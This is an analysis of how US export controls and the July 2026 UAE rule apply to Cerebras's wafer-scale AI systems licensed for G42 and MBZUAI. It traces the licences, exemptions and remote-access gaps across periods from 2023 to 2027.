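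Cerebras didn't need an export licence for these G42 systems because they never left the US. Installing a computer in California isn't an export, even if its owner is in Abu Dhabi. In *Risk Factors*, Cerebras wrote that every system G42 had bought or ordered by then was in the US or likely to go there.

G42's engineers could also use the machines from Abu Dhabi, since BIS didn't treat cloud computing as an export. So from late 2023, G42 needed a licence to install a single CS-2 in the UAE but not to use 64 of them in California. Semafor reports that G42 used Condor Galaxy to train its Arabic language model, Jais, and that in October 2024 it had four times as much computing capacity in the US as in the UAE.

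This apparent loophole isn't specific to wafer-scale processors, because G42 could also have used GPUs in the United States remotely. Keeping the machines there also avoids one of the main risks of exporting them. A machine in Santa Clara is hard to divert to China, and US authorities can inspect it, but they have less control over what customers do with it remotely. In January 2024, the US government proposed making cloud providers verify foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs. In May 2026, Cerebras still described this as a proposal it was monitoring.

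### How the controls reached the UAE

Before the October 2023 rule, Cerebras could probably have sent CS-2s to Abu Dhabi without a licence. The wafer was apparently outside 3A090 because its external links were too slow, and 3A090 didn't require licences for the UAE anyway. Neither reason applied after the rule took effect on 17 November 2023.

BIS extended the licence requirement to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. This covered the UAE because it was in D:4, the missile technology group, which has little to do with AI. The review policy was much more lenient for the UAE than for China. BIS generally presumed approval for D:1 and D:4 destinations outside D:5, unless the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

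Despite that presumption, US officials spent several weeks delaying or not answering license applications for the Middle East, including the UAE, Bloomberg reported in May 2024 (reprinted by AJOT as *US is slowing AI chip exports to Middle East by Nvidia, AMD*). The aim was to give Washington time to work out a broader approach. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. delays Nvidia, AMD AI GPU export licenses to Middle East* lists the government's worries as resale to China, use by Chinese companies through the cloud, and military use.

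It is unclear whether the delays affected Cerebras, which declined to comment. A few months later, the company wrote in *Risk Factors* that export rules had not yet hurt its business in the UAE. This is plausible because G42's machines were all staying in the US.

Some observers seem to have missed the requirement. The Next Platform's *Cerebras Needs Wall Street To Expand Beyond One Core Customer*, written after the 2024 filing, presumed that Cerebras wouldn't face export controls because the UAE is a US ally, but the controls had already applied for most of a year.

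### The licences Cerebras obtained

Cerebras has disclosed licences for the CS-2, the CS-3 and the CS-4. It hasn't published the dates when BIS granted them, so the table gives the dates of the prospectuses in which it disclosed the licences.

| System | TPP per machine | Recipients in the UAE | Disclosed | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS-2 | 120,000 | G42 | September 2024 | not published |
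| CS-2 | 120,000 | G42 and MBZUAI | May 2026 | not published |
| CS-3 | 250,000 | G42 and MBZUAI | May 2026 | not published |
| CS-4 | about 1,500,000 | G42 and MBZUAI | May 2026 | not published |

BIS probably granted the first CS-2 licence between November 2023, when the licence requirement began, and September 2024. Cerebras launched the CS-3 in March 2024 but mentioned only a CS-2 licence that September, so BIS probably licensed the CS-3 later. In October 2025, Semafor described the export rules for G42 as still undefined, which suggests that the CS-3 licence may have come with or after the US government's general approval for G42 the following month.

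Cerebras disclosed its licence to export the CS-4 three months before it announced the machine in August 2026. The CS-4 has six times the TPP of the CS-3, but there is no public sign that this made the licence harder to get.

The licences require both Cerebras and its customer to meet "rigorous security and compliance obligations" meant to prevent diversion and abuse, according to Cerebras's May 2026 prospectus. Cerebras didn't describe these obligations there, but it expected to spend more on processes, technology and staff to meet them. If either company fails to meet them, BIS can revoke a licence, even after Cerebras has built the machines, and Cerebras could also face fines or lose its export privileges.

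BIS doesn't seem to have publicly refused any Cerebras application for G42. It's also unclear how many machines, if any, Cerebras has shipped to the UAE under these licences.

### The November 2025 approval

The US and UAE governments agreed to cooperate on AI in May 2025, when President Trump visited the Gulf. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* describes an agreement that lets the UAE buy up to 500,000 chips. The first licences followed in October and included no chips for G42. They covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers with projects in the UAE, such as Oracle, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025).

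Cerebras was already planning to expand in the UAE. It told Semafor that month that it wanted 40 megawatts of computing power in Abu Dhabi and planned to increase its staff there from 18 to 50. Its machines would go into the UAE–US AI Campus, which has a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts.

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department announced that G42 could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. If the department was counting single GPUs, 35,000 GB300s would have a combined TPP of 2.1 billion, more than even the doubled country allotment in the AI Diffusion Rule.

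The department made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", with BIS monitoring compliance. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that BIS was still "engaging" with the companies about the details, so apparently not all of them were settled. G42 (2025) announced that the chips would come under its Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance framework it said was approved under US guidelines. It's hard to judge how much protection the framework gives without its terms.

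It is unclear whether this approval covered Cerebras machines. Pietsch described it as covering Nvidia chips, while Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) described chips with computing power equivalent to 35,000 GB300s. The second description is closer to the Commerce Department's wording and would allow for other suppliers. G42 said the decision would support its work with companies including Cerebras, Microsoft, AMD and Qualcomm, but the department didn't mention Cerebras.

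Most likely, the approval set a ceiling for G42 and each supplier still needed its own licence. Exporters normally hold export licences, and Cerebras says it obtained the licences for G42 itself. No public document confirms that Cerebras's machines counted towards the ceiling.

If they did, the counting method could have mattered. A CS-3 uses about 23 kilowatts, so 40 megawatts would power at most 1,740, and fewer after allowing for cooling. That many CS-3s equal about 7,200 GB300s by TPP, a fifth of the ceiling, but about 43,500 by advertised 16-bit speed, which exceeds it.

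### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from group D:4 to A:5, the group for close partners. It also removed the UAE from D:3, which concerns chemical and biological weapons. In its Federal Register rule, BIS cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its system for controlling trade in sensitive goods.

The change would normally have ended the UAE's licence requirement for AI chips, which applied because the UAE was in Country Group D:4. BIS kept the requirement by two methods. It added the UAE by name to the regulation for the lower-performance 3A090.b category. For 3A090.a, which includes every Cerebras wafer, it announced that it would keep enforcing the worldwide requirement in the UAE but not in most other places. The UAE therefore gained close-partner status for many goods, but not automatically for AI chips.

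BIS then exempted these recipients:

- **UAE government agencies**, including the Ministry of Defence. State-owned corporations don't qualify, and neither do agencies' contractors or grantees.
- **G42 and Core42**, until 6 April 2027.
- **Eight US companies and their subsidiaries:** Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Their exemption has no end date.

A shipment is exempt only if the ultimate consignee (the final recipient) and all end users are on the list. Other parties, such as the purchaser or an intermediate consignee, don't have to be listed. The US companies and government agencies can also receive many other sensitive goods under a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, but G42 and Core42 got only the exemption for advanced computing items.

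Exporters still have to check each deal. BIS noted that listing doesn't override its controls on particular end uses and end users. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises companies to continue screening for restricted parties, end uses and sanctions, and to keep records.

The exemption has no limit on quantity, so the ceiling of 35,000 GB300s seems not to restrict new shipments to G42, unless it survives in an agreement that isn't public. The security conditions in Cerebras's licences presumably don't apply to machines shipped without a licence. BIS still has some leverage over G42, because the exemption runs for less than nine months and G42 will want to keep it.

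### Machines that Cerebras would run itself

Cerebras can sell CS-3s to G42 without a licence, but it would need one to install the same machines in its own Abu Dhabi data centre. It would then be the ultimate consignee, and it isn't on the list of exempt US companies. The requirement would apply even though Cerebras is American and made the machines. Renting all of the capacity to G42 probably wouldn't remove it, since Cerebras would still be the company receiving and running the hardware.

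| Who would receive and run CS-3s in the UAE | Licence needed under the July 2026 rule? |
|---|---|
| G42 or Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| OpenAI, Amazon or another listed US company | No |
| A UAE government agency | No |
| MBZUAI | Probably |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Cerebras or its UAE subsidiary | Yes |

The omission probably isn't a judgement on Cerebras, since Nvidia and AMD aren't on the list either, and most of the companies on it run large data centres or develop AI models. But the omission may matter more to Cerebras than to other chip makers because it has its own cloud business. The company hasn't said who would own or operate its 40 megawatts in Abu Dhabi.

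Cerebras could get around the problem by selling the machines to G42 and helping to maintain them. Its UAE subsidiary could also import them as an intermediate consignee, provided it passed them on and wasn't an end user. Cerebras also has large deals with two listed companies. In its 2026 prospectus, it reported that OpenAI had agreed to deploy 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing power and that it had begun a partnership with Amazon's cloud business. Neither company would need a licence to receive and run Cerebras machines in the UAE.

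Cerebras could also ask to join the list by applying to BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. For a company that wants to run its own machines, joining the list could be simpler than getting a licence for each project.

MBZUAI's status is less clear, which matters because the university provided most of Cerebras's revenue in 2025. BIS didn't list it by name. It might count as a government agency, but BIS excluded state-owned corporations and grantees, so an exporter would be unwise to assume that it does. Until BIS clarifies this, Cerebras's existing licences for MBZUAI are probably more valuable to the company than those for G42.

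### G42 after April 2027

The exemption for G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS wrote in the Federal Register rule that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their status. The condition suggests that somebody was already discussing a change in G42's ownership or legal home. BIS didn't define a US company, so it is unclear whether G42 would need American owners, a US headquarters or only a US legal entity.

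Becoming a US company might not be enough for G42 to keep its exemption. Cerebras is a US company and still has no exemption, because BIS exempts companies by name. Read literally, the note in the regulation ends G42's exemption on 6 April unless BIS acts, even if G42 has become a US company. BIS presumably intends to renew the listing in that case, but exporters with deliveries planned for the spring would want written confirmation.

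If the exemption lapsed, the licences Cerebras obtained before July 2026 could matter again, provided they were still valid and covered enough machines.

### The arguments over access

Supporters of licensing mostly argue that the US should want its allies to depend on American technology. Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told Semafor that the US was "in a competitive battle" and that selling to the Gulf was very much in the country's interest. In the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward*, the council's president made a similar point about winning the AI race. G42 promised to match in the US whatever it builds in the UAE.

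These people have an interest in the sales, but some evidence supports their argument. G42 used to have ties with the Chinese technology company Huawei. According to EnterpriseAM, it signed a national security agreement with the US to cut those ties and sell all its Chinese investments. Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman, had been among the lawmakers worried about G42, and NBC Miami quotes him saying he was glad it was reducing its exposure to Chinese companies. G42 presumably signed the agreement in large part to get access to American chips, so the prospect of sales seems to have given the US real influence.

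The case is weaker when it relies on general friendship between the two countries. In the July rule, BIS mentioned that the UAE had invested over $1 trillion in the US, but that is little evidence of where a chip will end up. BIS also called the UAE a "critical global commercial and logistics hub", which makes it a convenient place to divert goods from. The BIS officer in the UAE, who works with the authorities there on sensitive shipments, is more relevant. BIS itself doesn't seem entirely convinced, since it kept the licence requirement for everyone who isn't on the list.

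Wafer-scale machines probably reduce one of the two risks that critics worry about, which is smuggling. A CS-3 would be awkward to smuggle because it is about as bulky as two GPU servers and needs specialised software and support from a single company. A 40-megawatt site would hold at most about 1,740 of them, compared with over 27,000 H100s for the same total TPP. Although a missing CS-3 would be a larger loss than a missing GPU, it would be much easier to notice, and an inspector could count all the machines in a day or two.

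Remote access is harder to control because no machine has to move. Core42 already sells Cerebras computing power over the internet. In August 2025, Cerebras and Core42 announced that customers around the world could use OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B through Core42's cloud at 3,000 tokens per second. That service isn't very alarming, since anyone can download the model and run it elsewhere. Renting whole machines to a Chinese company to train its own models would be more serious. The list of exempt recipients doesn't prevent this, because a company that rents computing power doesn't receive the machine and so presumably isn't one of its end users.

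The November 2026 data-centre rule's threshold for computing power provided to Chinese companies equals 48 CS-3s, less than 3 per cent of a 40-megawatt site. The rule appears to be an end-use control, and if so, G42's exemption doesn't override it. A UAE data centre could still rent a smaller amount to Chinese companies without triggering this rule, and BIS would have to rely on exporters and operators to identify the real customers.

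### What the thresholds decided

The 3A090 thresholds decided that Cerebras needed a licence, and with wafers so far above the TPP limit, the decision wasn't close.

They didn't decide whether G42 would get the machines. The table follows the same CS-2 through the rules:

| Period | Sent to G42 in Abu Dhabi | Installed for G42 in California |
|---|---|---|
| Before 17 November 2023 | Probably no licence needed | No licence needed |
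| 17 November 2023 to 9 July 2026 | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| 10 July 2026 to 6 April 2027 | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| After 6 April 2027 | Licence needed, unless BIS extends the exemption | No licence needed |

Performance explains only part of the first change, when BIS dropped the bandwidth test, and none of the later ones. The rest depended on location, country groups and a list of names. A slower machine would have helped G42 only if Cerebras had cut the CS-2's arithmetic performance by about 96 per cent. BIS also licensed the much faster CS-4 to the same two customers.
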